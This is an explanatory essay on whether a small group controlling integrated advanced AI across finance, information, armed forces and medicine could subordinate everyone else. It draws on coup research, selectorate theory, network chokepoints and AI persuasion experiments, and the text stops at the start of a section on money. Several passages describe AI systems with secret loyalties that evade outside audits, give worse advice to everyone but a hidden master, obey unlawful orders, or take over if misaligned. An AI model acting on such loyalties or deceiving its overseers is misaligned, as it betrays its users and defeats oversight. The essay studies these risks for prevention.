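# Could a few people who control integrated advanced AI subordinate everyone else?

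## What exactly is being claimed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may one day do much of the work that keeps a society running. People who study how societies should direct and restrain the technology, a field called AI governance, worry that it could leave a very small group in charge of everyone else. One form of that worry concerns AI that links several services. If the same AI runs banking, medicine, public administration and the armed forces, then whoever instructs it might gain power even over people who never use it and never agreed to it. The claim is only about what such a group could do, and it leaves open whether the group would want to do it or would rule well.

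In a fictional example, a retired bus driver has never typed a word into an AI program, but her bank uses one to approve payments. Her clinic uses the same one to read scans and decide who sees a doctor first, and the state uses it to pay her pension and check her identity. She chose none of this, and most days she notices only that the queues are shorter. But the people who direct the system could stop her card, her prescriptions and her pension with one instruction, and every other bank and clinic within her reach runs on the same system. Each part of this example may prove hard to bring about.

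### The people involved

An integrated AI system is AI that runs or connects several essential systems, so that whoever directs it can act through all of them at once. It can consist of more than one program. A family of models from one company would count if they were all controlled through one chain of command, but the AI used by ten banks with ten different suppliers would not. The controllers are the few people whose instructions the system follows, such as company executives, officials or officers. Non-participants are the people and states with no say over the system.

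Subordination means that people must comply with the controllers because they cannot leave, refuse or replace them. Great wealth or a huge market share does not amount to subordination while people can still do any of these things. A citizen of a democracy cannot refuse to pay her taxes, but she can emigrate or help vote the government out. A monopoly supplier may overcharge its customers for years and still answer to a regulator.

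The claim is easiest to defend for non-participants who use the system but have no say in it, because they already depend on it. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which problems to work on, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagined elections in which the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and voters go along because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people hear and believe. Those voters might well call themselves free, but whether they are subordinate depends on whether they could get a different policy if they wanted one.

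People who refuse the system are harder to subordinate, because the controllers must hold something those people cannot do without and cannot get from anyone else. The bus driver depends on the controllers in this way, but someone who has cash savings, relatives abroad and an old-fashioned village doctor may not. A state that refuses is harder still to subordinate, because it has territory, an army and perhaps nuclear weapons, and cutting off its software will not by itself make it obey.

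The controllers can't threaten to withdraw AI from people who don't have access to it. The danger to those people comes from the growing gap between them and those who have the system. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional scenario in which the American economy triples by 2035 while other nations stagnate, and a council in Washington decides which countries receive help from AI. The countries left out would be badly off, but a poor country that everyone leaves alone is not subordinate to anyone. These countries would be subordinated only if the controllers wanted something they had and were able to take it.

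### The argument in steps

No single author makes the whole argument. The version below is reconstructed from the work of several writers, who might not accept all of it.

1. AI does the work of the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed: soldiers, officials, engineers, workers who pay taxes.
2. AI runs the systems on which ordinary life depends, among them information, finance, armed force and medicine.
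3. One integrated AI system connects them, so that an instruction from one place takes effect in all.
4. A few people decide what that system does, and nobody outside the group can check or overrule them.
5. Nobody outside the group can build a rival system in time, or resist by other means such as law, strikes, sabotage or war.

If all five hold, the controllers can subordinate everyone else.

Without the first premise, a soldier may still refuse an order and an engineer may still leak it. Without the second, the controllers have a powerful tool but no leverage over ordinary people such as a bus driver. The fourth premise fails if a court or parliament has real authority over the system, and the fifth is weaker if a bank runs on someone else's AI.

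The third premise, integration, matters much more for some controllers than for others. A ruler with an obedient robot army could take over banks and clinics one after another, whether or not they were already connected, so integration looks dispensable for controllers who already have overwhelming force. The executives of a software company command no troops, so a connected system might be their only way to exert power over everyone.

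The whole list also rests on the assumption that the system does what its controllers tell it. If it pursued its own goals instead, the result would be an AI takeover, and the controllers would be among the people it ruled.

The conclusion depends on five premises, which calls for some caution. If someone gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent, the conclusion would have about a 17% chance. Given those estimates, that figure probably understates the risk, because some of the premises make others more likely. A developer far ahead of its rivals will find it easier to win contracts from banks, hospitals and armies, and people whose labour nobody needs will find it harder to insist on oversight. "Everyone else" is also ambiguous. It can mean the rest of one country or the rest of the world, and the premises could hold for a country without holding for the world.

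### Where the idea comes from

The newsletter essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* begins its history of the idea in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing still cleverer machines. He thought this cycle could continue until humans were far behind. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) named one possible outcome of such a process. A singleton is a world order with one highest decision-making agency. That agency can, among other things, prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

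A singleton need not subordinate anyone in the sense used here. Bostrom's examples include a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and a democratic world republic, whose citizens could replace those who govern them. He thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. He lists the case of a few people with a runaway technological lead among the disasters that a good singleton, set up in advance, could avert. In this scenario, a state, an elite group or even an individual gains a decisive advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources. He adds that the privileged group might then form a singleton itself.

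In his account, a bad singleton would be so dangerous because there would be no outside, so people would have nowhere to go and no other society could correct it. When one state among many goes wrong, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, foreign inventions arrive, and the example of better-run societies encourages reformers. A group that subordinated a single country would still be subject to all of these checks.

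In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder prevail over all rivals combined. Such a lead would let a few people subordinate everyone else. The early Cold War is a rough parallel. The United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower recoiled from the expected death toll, and the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise.

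In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace (2014) granted that the United States might have dominated the world with the bomb but pointed out that it would have been hard for any small group involved to do so. The advantage belonged to a country, and using it required the cooperation of a great many people. Getting from a national lead to rule by a few therefore requires two premises that military superiority doesn't establish: the first, that AI takes the place of those people, and the fourth, that control stays narrow.

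Most later writing on decisive advantage still treated states as the main actors. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which was read by many people in American technology and government circles, forecast a race between the United States and China for exclusive control of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this family of views the dominance doctrine. Its adherents expect that AI will eventually automate AI research, so that even a small lead keeps growing. They expect that the leader can then use this lead to build weapons that easily neutralise every opponent. They also assume that the operators will keep the AI under control.

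Amadori and colleagues compare the dominance doctrine with two others. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept much the same pace of progress but expect humans to lose control of the AI. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks, perhaps with extreme concentration of wealth and mass manipulation, but without giving anyone the military means to prevail over all others. The reconstructed argument applies to the whole world only if something like the dominance doctrine is true. Within a single country, a fair part of the argument could hold even if the replacement doctrine is right.

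In 2025 attention moved from states to the people within them. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Hadshar (2025) then wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, which appeared in April. She updated it in December.

### Its place within power concentration

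Power concentration, the broader subject, means that fewer people make the important decisions. In the extreme form that 80,000 Hours considers, a small number of people make all of them. Subordination also requires that everyone else can no longer leave, refuse or replace the people deciding.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause. In misuse, people deliberately do harm with AI. In misalignment, the AI pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. Systemic risks arise from the way AI becomes part of society, without anyone intending them. The paper classes power concentration as systemic. The claim here could involve both systemic risk and misuse, because a connected system could form without ill intent, as each bank and ministry picks the cheapest supplier, and somebody could then deliberately misuse it.

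The 80,000 Hours profile describes three routes to extreme concentration. The most dramatic is a power grab, in which someone uses AI to seize an existing institution. Conspirators have usually needed many people to support them and help them organise, but with a big enough AI workforce they might need nobody, which illustrates the first premise. The profile's main example is an automated military coup. Someone might train military AI to obey a head of state instead of the law, hack it, or give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent users. These methods also satisfy the premise of narrow control, since they take courts and legislators out of the chain of command. But a coup captures one institution, and 80,000 Hours concedes that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

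Economic forces could also subordinate people, but more slowly. Governments now have selfish reasons to look after their people, because healthy and contented workers pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Those reasons would fade if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue. In the extreme case, one company or country would grow richer than the rest of the world combined. This scenario supports the premise that AI replaces people, but its support for the premise that rivals cannot catch up is shaky. 80,000 Hours notes that to outgrow the world, an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. Paul Christiano, commenting in the discussion that KatjaGrace hosted, thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking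 the world's resources without serious repercussions.

On the remaining route, which 80,000 Hours calls epistemic interference, people lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it. Companies may develop AI in secret. Advice from AI may favour the firms that built it, and well-equipped lobbyists could tailor a campaign to each member of a legislature. Change might also be too fast for most people to understand. These possibilities support the premise that outsiders cannot resist. If people get their news and advice through AI, this route also illustrates what AI's hold on one essential system could mean in practice. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied of the three routes and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration of power alone. The greater worry is that the routes reinforce one another, because wealth buys political influence and people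 who are confused can more easily be deprived of both.

None of the three routes depends on one system that connects banks, clinics and armies. The profile comes closest in its fictional scenario, where a company called Apex AI supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers of the council that oversees American AI development. Apex's executives eventually steer the council through the reports and recommendations its members see. Even in this scenario, the important systems are government and information systems, and medicine plays no part. The present claim adds integration to the literature on power concentration, and support for that addition has to come from other sources.

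### How experts rate the wider risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the best recent survey of expert opinion on power concentration. Saeri, Graham and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, spreading 100 percentage points for each risk over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or damage on the scale of global democratic collapse.

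If governments and companies carry on as they are, the panel expected power centralisation to reach an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. It gave a mean probability of 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that the harm would be catastrophic by late 2030. With pragmatic and cost-effective countermeasures, the figure fell to 11%, and only five risks, including power centralisation, stayed above 10%. When all the experts picked their three greatest worries from the full list, 23.5% chose power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

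Two of the panel's other judgements fit the argument. The experts agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralisation, which is consistent with the view that people who use a system without any say in it are the most exposed. For most risks, they also named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors, and these are three of the four systems in the second premise.

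The 18% estimate is less reliable than its precision suggests. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that power centralisation has no historical base rate. They mention forecasting tournaments with estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, although one of those tournaments set the threshold for catastrophe at 800 million deaths instead of one million.

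The wording of the category matters even more, because experts rated "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", which also covers growing inequality and companies keeping most of the gains from AI. A loss of 100 billion dollars would count as a catastrophe. Nobody asked the panel about a few people ruling through one connected system, so the 18% includes many outcomes in which the bus driver could still change banks and vote the government out.

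## Why might a few people no longer need anyone else's cooperation?

A dictator needs other people to carry out orders. Soldiers guard the palace, clerks collect taxes and engineers keep the electricity on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how humans could slowly lose influence to AI, points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. The argument's first premise is that AI could do this work instead. How much that would matter depends on what these workers can now demand or prevent.

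### The coalition a ruler has to satisfy

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. In an autocracy, the winning coalition is often a small group of powerful people, and the selectorate is everyone whose military rank or party membership lets them hope to make and break leaders.

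Leaders can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, which go only to their supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, they will prefer to split the money and get $100 each. With more than 50 supporters, each share would be less than $20, so they will prefer the public good. People outside that group therefore do better when the leader needs many supporters, even if the leader doesn't care about them.

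Supporters have more reason to stay loyal when the selectorate is large relative to the coalition. A supporter who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of keeping her privileges, because the new leader may choose other allies. In the model, her chance of a place in the new coalition is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has 10 members, her chance is 50% with a selectorate of 20 but only 1% with a selectorate of 1,000. In the larger selectorate, she will probably stay loyal even to a leader who gives her little.

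Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, added taxes and revolutions to the theory. Their condition for the government's budget includes the extra tax that a ruler gets from healthy and productive people:

R + N × r × f(g) ≥ p × g + W × z

The left side is income. N is the number of residents, r is the tax rate, and f(g) is what each resident produces when the government provides an amount g of public goods. R is "free" revenue, such as oil money or foreign aid, which arrives whether or not the residents work. The right side is spending, where p is the price of public goods and z is the private payment to each member of the coalition.

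Some public goods, such as free speech and freedom of assembly, also help people organise a revolt, so a threatened ruler can either appease the population or make it harder to organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with free revenue tended to respond to revolutionary pressure by cutting public goods, and were more likely to become more authoritarian. Governments without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise.

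Neither paper is about AI, but AI could change two terms of this budget at once. Income from machines that do people's work would resemble free revenue, and machines that replace soldiers and officials would reduce W. Oil states show only the effect of the revenue, because their rulers still have people to pay. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, these states use their wealth to keep the loyalty of social elites and the army. A ruler with an obedient machine army might have to pay only the suppliers of its spare parts.

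*Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of how well selectorate theory fits autocracies, argues that *selectorate* and *winning coalition* may not be very useful concepts in countries where no real rules govern who takes power next. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the statistical method behind the theory's main evidence leaves out relevant variables and so biases the results. These are good reasons to doubt that coalition size explains most of the difference between democracies and dictatorships. But the argument about AI requires only the simpler idea that a leader who needs fewer people has to please fewer people, which these criticisms weaken much less.

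### How soldiers and citizens bring rulers down

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* explains military coups by what soldiers expect of one another, according to a summary by Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers don't want to kill their comrades or end up on the losing side, so each does what he thinks the others will do. Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Some call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see if anyone objects.

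If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others support the new regime. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could seize power this way even if most of the rest preferred the old government, because they wouldn't know that others shared their preference. They couldn't safely ask, since that would mark them as opponents of the new regime.

A head of state can also gradually remove the checks on his own power, which Davidson calls an executive coup. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. This kind of coup requires many willing helpers over a long period. The leader has to offer them an ideology and plausible justifications, which limits how openly he can grab power.

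Even after a successful coup, the new rulers need everyone else to keep doing their jobs so that the country functions. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society.

Unarmed citizens can exploit the same dependence. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared violent and nonviolent campaigns since 1900 and found that the nonviolent ones had succeeded about twice as often. It attributed this partly to large, peaceful movements being better at persuading soldiers and officials to change sides. Chenoweth later found that success rates had dropped sharply in the 2010s, although nonviolent campaigns still did better than violent ones. Mass protest was thus becoming less reliable even against human police, and it would lose one of its main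 strengths against drones, which have no sympathies or family ties for protesters to appeal to.

### Three ways AI could remove this dependence

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors, all of which require AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote in April 2025.

AI staff could be loyal to a single leader or a small group. Today a dictator's dissatisfied supporters can abandon or overthrow him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that a dictator with an army and police force of completely loyal drones and robots would no longer face that risk, and could also use them to suppress uprisings. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect such loyalty by default, because there will probably be pressure to make military and government AI obey the law. But leaders have the authority and the motive to push for AI that obeys them instead.

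In one of their scenarios, tensions with a rival power are rising and the army is in a hurry to buy robots. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. This can happen even if nobody is planning a coup when the army buys the robots. If the head of state did seize power, he could later replace even the allies who had helped him.

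AI systems could also have secret loyalties, for instance to an executive at the company that built them. A developer can copy such a system into thousands of offices, whereas a human spy can work in only one. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the most likely source of these loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports tests in which such loyalties were hard for outside auditors to detect.

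A few people could gain exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities, such as weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. This could be dangerous even while every soldier and official is still human, whereas loyal AI staff are dangerous only once they hold important jobs. Exclusive access could help a politician win elections and find legal loopholes, or help a company design weapons without employing anyone who might warn the authorities. The group with access could shrink as development costs rise, as governments centralise AI projects, or as AI speeds up the leading project's own research. Keeping dangerous capabilities from the public can also be a sensible safety measure, so limiting access to a small group wouldn't necessarily look suspicious.

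These risk factors reinforce one another. A head of state with far better AI than anyone else would get better political advice on how to have loyal systems installed in the army. A company executive with the same advantage could hide loyalties in the company's AI that outsiders, with weaker tools, would struggle to find. If obedient AI has already replaced the company's engineers, there may be no employee left to object or tell a journalist. An AI with a secret loyalty could also do its best work only for its real master and give everyone else worse advice, which would create exclusive access even though every customer had officially bought the same product. Forethought therefore judges the risk of a coup to be higher than it would be if the factors were independent.

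### How many workers could AI supply?

Forethought estimates that in 2030 one AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of an AI system that works as well as a person. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the roughly 1,800 hours that the average American worker works, so together the copies could do the work of about 5 to 50 billion people.

The estimate of 5 to 50 billion workers assumes that AI will need no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. But estimates of the brain's computation in Forethought's notes range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, a ten-thousandfold difference, and the notes give a much wider estimate of 5 million to 50 billion workers. The figure of 5 to 50 billion is therefore at the high end of what the method allows. Earlier guesses were also lower. *Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's expectation of about 30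 million copies of GPT-6, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matches people's general abilities.

In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do. It measures work in eight-hour days, so the fivefold adjustment for working hours doesn't apply.

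Epoch AI started from the roughly 19 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, that OpenAI's models were producing each day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would imply that the models' output was the equivalent of 80 million workers. But in tests on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to match a day of human work, which implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's central estimate combines the two approaches.

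Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a mid-range estimate of a brain's gives only about 100,000 workers, or 70 times fewer. This comparison suggests that Forethought's assumption about efficiency isn't obviously too generous. AI may already get more work out of each unit of computation than a brain would on tasks it can do at all, but extra copies don't help with tasks it can't do.

OpenAI would need roughly a 700-fold increase to get from 7 million workers to 5 billion. If its computing power doubled every year for five years, it would have 32 times as much, enough for about 220 million workers. To reach 5 billion, the amount of work it gets from each chip would also have to almost double every year. Both could happen, but hundreds of millions of workers by the end of 2030 seems a safer guess than billions.

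The exact number of AI workers hardly matters to a small group that wants power. The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff, so 7 million AI workers would already make up an enormous army and civil service if they could do those jobs. And coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. It matters more whether AI can replace the particular people who could stop the group, and we can't tell that from the number of copies.

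### When an order is unlawful

Suppose a general gives 100 officers an unlawful order, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that none refuses is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Suppose the general instead gives the order to 100 copies of one AI model. If the copies all respond the same way, and there is a 5% chance that they refuse, the chance that none refuses is 95%.

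On average, five refuse in both cases. But a few of the officers will almost always refuse, whereas either none of the copies will or all hundred will. Which group protects people better depends on how many refusals it takes to stop the general. If one is enough, because a single officer can warn parliament or the press, the human officers are much safer. If it takes 20 to leave the general short of troops, the officers have less than a one-in-a-million chance of stopping him, while the copies have a one-in-twenty chance.

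Because every copy of a model gives the same answer, copying can also help uphold the law. If developers train the model to refuse unlawful orders 99% of the time, then 99 times out of 100 every copy refuses and the general has no troops. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse, among other safeguards. But refusing to take part may not be enough. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if 10% of the AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

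Real officers don't decide independently either. Singh says they watch one another closely. Davidson says that American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their comrades to feel the same, so an American president who ordered a coup might face close to a hundred refusals. In another country, nobody might refuse after a convincing radio broadcast. The 0.6% figure therefore overstates how reliable human officers are. The 95% figure is also too simple, because copies of a model may answer differently if they receive different instructions or information.

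A human plotter has to guess what his officers will do, because any officer he asks might expose him. Whoever trains a model can influence how it will respond before a crisis begins, and can test it in private. A society that automates its army therefore relies less on the conscience of many officers and more on the few people who write the model's rules, and on anyone with the authority to check them.

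### Work that still needs people

A general with a loyal drone army would still need people to repair the drones until robots could do it. Davidson and his co-authors expect robots to take over physical work eventually. They cite Benjamin Todd's estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. But they concede that robots would need significant technical progress to match humans at all tasks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that, in scientific research, physical work will probably advance less than digital work by 2030. If the same is true of armies and power stations, AI will be able to replace their analysts long before it can replace their mechanics.

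Until then, the mechanics would have real power. If they could bring the regime down by stopping work, they would in effect belong to the winning coalition, and the ruler would have to keep them happy or afraid. But the ruler would ask less of them than of soldiers, who must be willing to shoot. A mechanic only has to turn up and fix things, and he may do that because he needs the wages. If the police were automated, the ruler could also punish strikers without needing willing policemen. Threats would work less well on people with rare skills, such as the engineers in a chip factory, because it is hard to tell whether a frightened expert is doing her best. The need for physical work and maintenance is a good reason to think that complete independence from other people is some way off, but not that it is impossible.

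Rulers also benefit when people see their rule as legitimate. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) draws on research by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who identify legitimation as a key way autocrats stay in power, alongside repression and buying off potential opponents. People who accept a ruler obey without constant policing. If machines make policing easier, the ruler needs less of that acceptance. Davidson makes a similar point about Ghana, where he thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced the people who stopped cooperating with the military government.

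This reply works only once the machines are in place. Before that, legislators have to pay for them, officials have to install them and courts have to allow it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces government staff with AI that puts his directives first. Officials resign and the media protest, but the judges let him continue. At every stage he depends on people who could still stop him, so he needs his popularity and at least the appearance of legality. Legitimacy therefore constrains a ruler more while he is becoming independent of other people than after he has succeeded.

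A ruler who no longer depended on people would depend on machines, which other people could attack. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) presents the case that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, partly because the technology crosses borders easily and hackers can strike from far away. Like the ruler, someone who hacked a robot army wouldn't have to win over any soldiers. Such attacks might well shorten a dictator's time in power, but the people he ruled would gain little if the hackers were another small group who wanted the army for themselves.

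## How could control of information, money, armed force and medicine bind people who stay out?

A ruler who needs nobody's labour could leave people alone, but to make them obey he needs power over them. The argument's second premise is that controlling the systems on which ordinary life depends would give him that power. Political scientists already study this kind of power in networks that have little to do with AI. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines how the United States used the world's banking and internet networks against its adversaries, and its theory helps to explain how a system can have power over people who never joined it.

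### What the holder of a hub can do

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. In many large networks, a few nodes have far more ties than the rest. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a payment service or a social network is worth more to each user when more people use it.

People can become dependent on a system without anyone planning it. In the 1970s, the First National City Bank of New York was building its own system for sending payment instructions between banks. Its rivals in Europe and America feared becoming dependent on it, so they founded a cooperative called SWIFT, which sent its first message in 1977. By 2016, SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and the banks all depended on it.

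Farrell and Newman distinguish two powers that come with such a hub. Whoever controls it can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The controller can also close the hub to others who must pass through it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both effects reach people who don't deal with the hub directly. If your bank sends its payments through SWIFT, whoever controls SWIFT can see and stop your transfers, even if you have never heard of it.

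To use these powers, a government needs a hub to control, legal or physical authority over that hub, and laws and agencies that let it exercise that authority. Farrell and Newman point out that the oil market has too many buyers and sellers to have a single point of control.

Their theory is about states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) uses a wider definition that covers any "actor" exploiting its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. That could include company executives, but a company's hub is always on some state's territory. In 1992, an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data, and SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia, complied.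 Executives who wanted to rule through a hub would therefore need a government that helped them or one that was too weak to stop them.

AI has its own hubs. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) names the chip companies TSMC and ASML, the cloud services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba, and the development of the most advanced models. A clinic that buys its AI from a small local firm could still depend on one of these large companies.

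The owner of a chokepoint can use it to hurt people, but subordinates them only if they comply. The controllers have to tell people what they want, and people have to believe that complying will stop the harm. Someone who expects to lose her bank account whatever she does has no reason to obey. Losing the account must also be worse for her than obeying, so the threat is more likely to make her pay a parking fine than betray someone.

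The cases of surveillance, exclusion and disruption below, from SWIFT to a hacked American health company, didn't need advanced AI. They are evidence of how much people depend on these systems, but claims about what AI would add are mostly inference. Persuasion is the exception, because researchers have directly tested how well advanced AI persuades people.

### Information: watching, filtering and persuading

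Most people learn about the world and talk to one another through networks that somebody else runs. Whoever controls these networks could watch people, filter what reaches them, or try to change their minds.

Surveillance is the oldest of these powers on the internet. Farrell and Newman report that roughly 300 cables carry 97% of the internet traffic between continents, and cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic passed through data centres in Northern Virginia. American agencies copied data where cables came ashore and where networks met, and could also legally demand records about foreigners from American technology companies. A woman in Lisbon with no account at any of these companies could still appear in their records if she wrote to a friend who had one.

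Collecting messages is easier than reading them. Suppose that 10 million people each send 50 messages a day. At five seconds per message, reading them all would take about 87,000 people working eight-hour shifts. AI would remove this limit. At 30 tokens per message, a day's messages would come to 15 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's models were producing more than a thousand times that many each day. A government could then search for people who were losing faith in it, as well as for people already under suspicion. But knowing what people think doesn't change what they do, so the government would still need another system, such as the police or the banks, to punish them.

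As the owner of the internet's hub, the United States had the technical means to shut people out, but it has been much more reluctant to filter the internet than to monitor it. According to Farrell and Newman, this was because it had few legal tools for making technology companies cut anyone off, had promoted an open internet abroad, and benefited from the worldwide success of American firms. The Chinese government excluded several of those firms and built up domestic rivals, which would be much harder for smaller countries and democracies.

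AI could make filtering harder to notice. A search engine shows competing links, whereas an AI assistant usually gives one answer, and the user doesn't see what it left out. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. In those regions, a biased assistant would reach most people only through the journalists, teachers and officials who used it.

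The best experimental evidence concerns persuasion. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and then rated the proposal again. The chats typically lasted about 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a machine. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

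Compared with that group, ordinary people recruited as persuaders moved opinions by 4.7 points. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, the best performers from a large persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The elite debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than these debaters did.

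Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved slightly, to 9.7 points, but were still about 4 points behind the AI.

The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly any more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of the claims were false.

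In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

These effects would be of limited use to a government that wanted to control its public. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid to take part, and without payment many people would leave the conversation long before 14 minutes had passed. Persuading somebody to give up her right to vote would also take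 a much larger change than moving her agreement with a policy by a few points.

Also, only one side spoke in the experiments. In an election, the other party could use AI too, and the two campaigns might largely cancel out. Persuasion becomes more dangerous when one side can keep the other from being heard, or when only one side has the best AI. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. Both parties might then have equal access to a model that was better at making one party's case. We also don't know whether a hundred conversations with an assistant someone already trusts would have a larger or more lasting effect than one conversation with a stranger.

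Avoiding chatbots gives only limited protection. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, so the retired bus driver could argue with an AI without realising it. Even if she never answered, she would live under the government her neighbours elected. A small lasting effect on voters' views could decide a close election. But people could still vote differently next time, and they are not subordinate as long as they can do that.

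### Money: being shut out of payments

Someone can cut off a person's access to money without physical force by instructing the companies that hold or transfer it.

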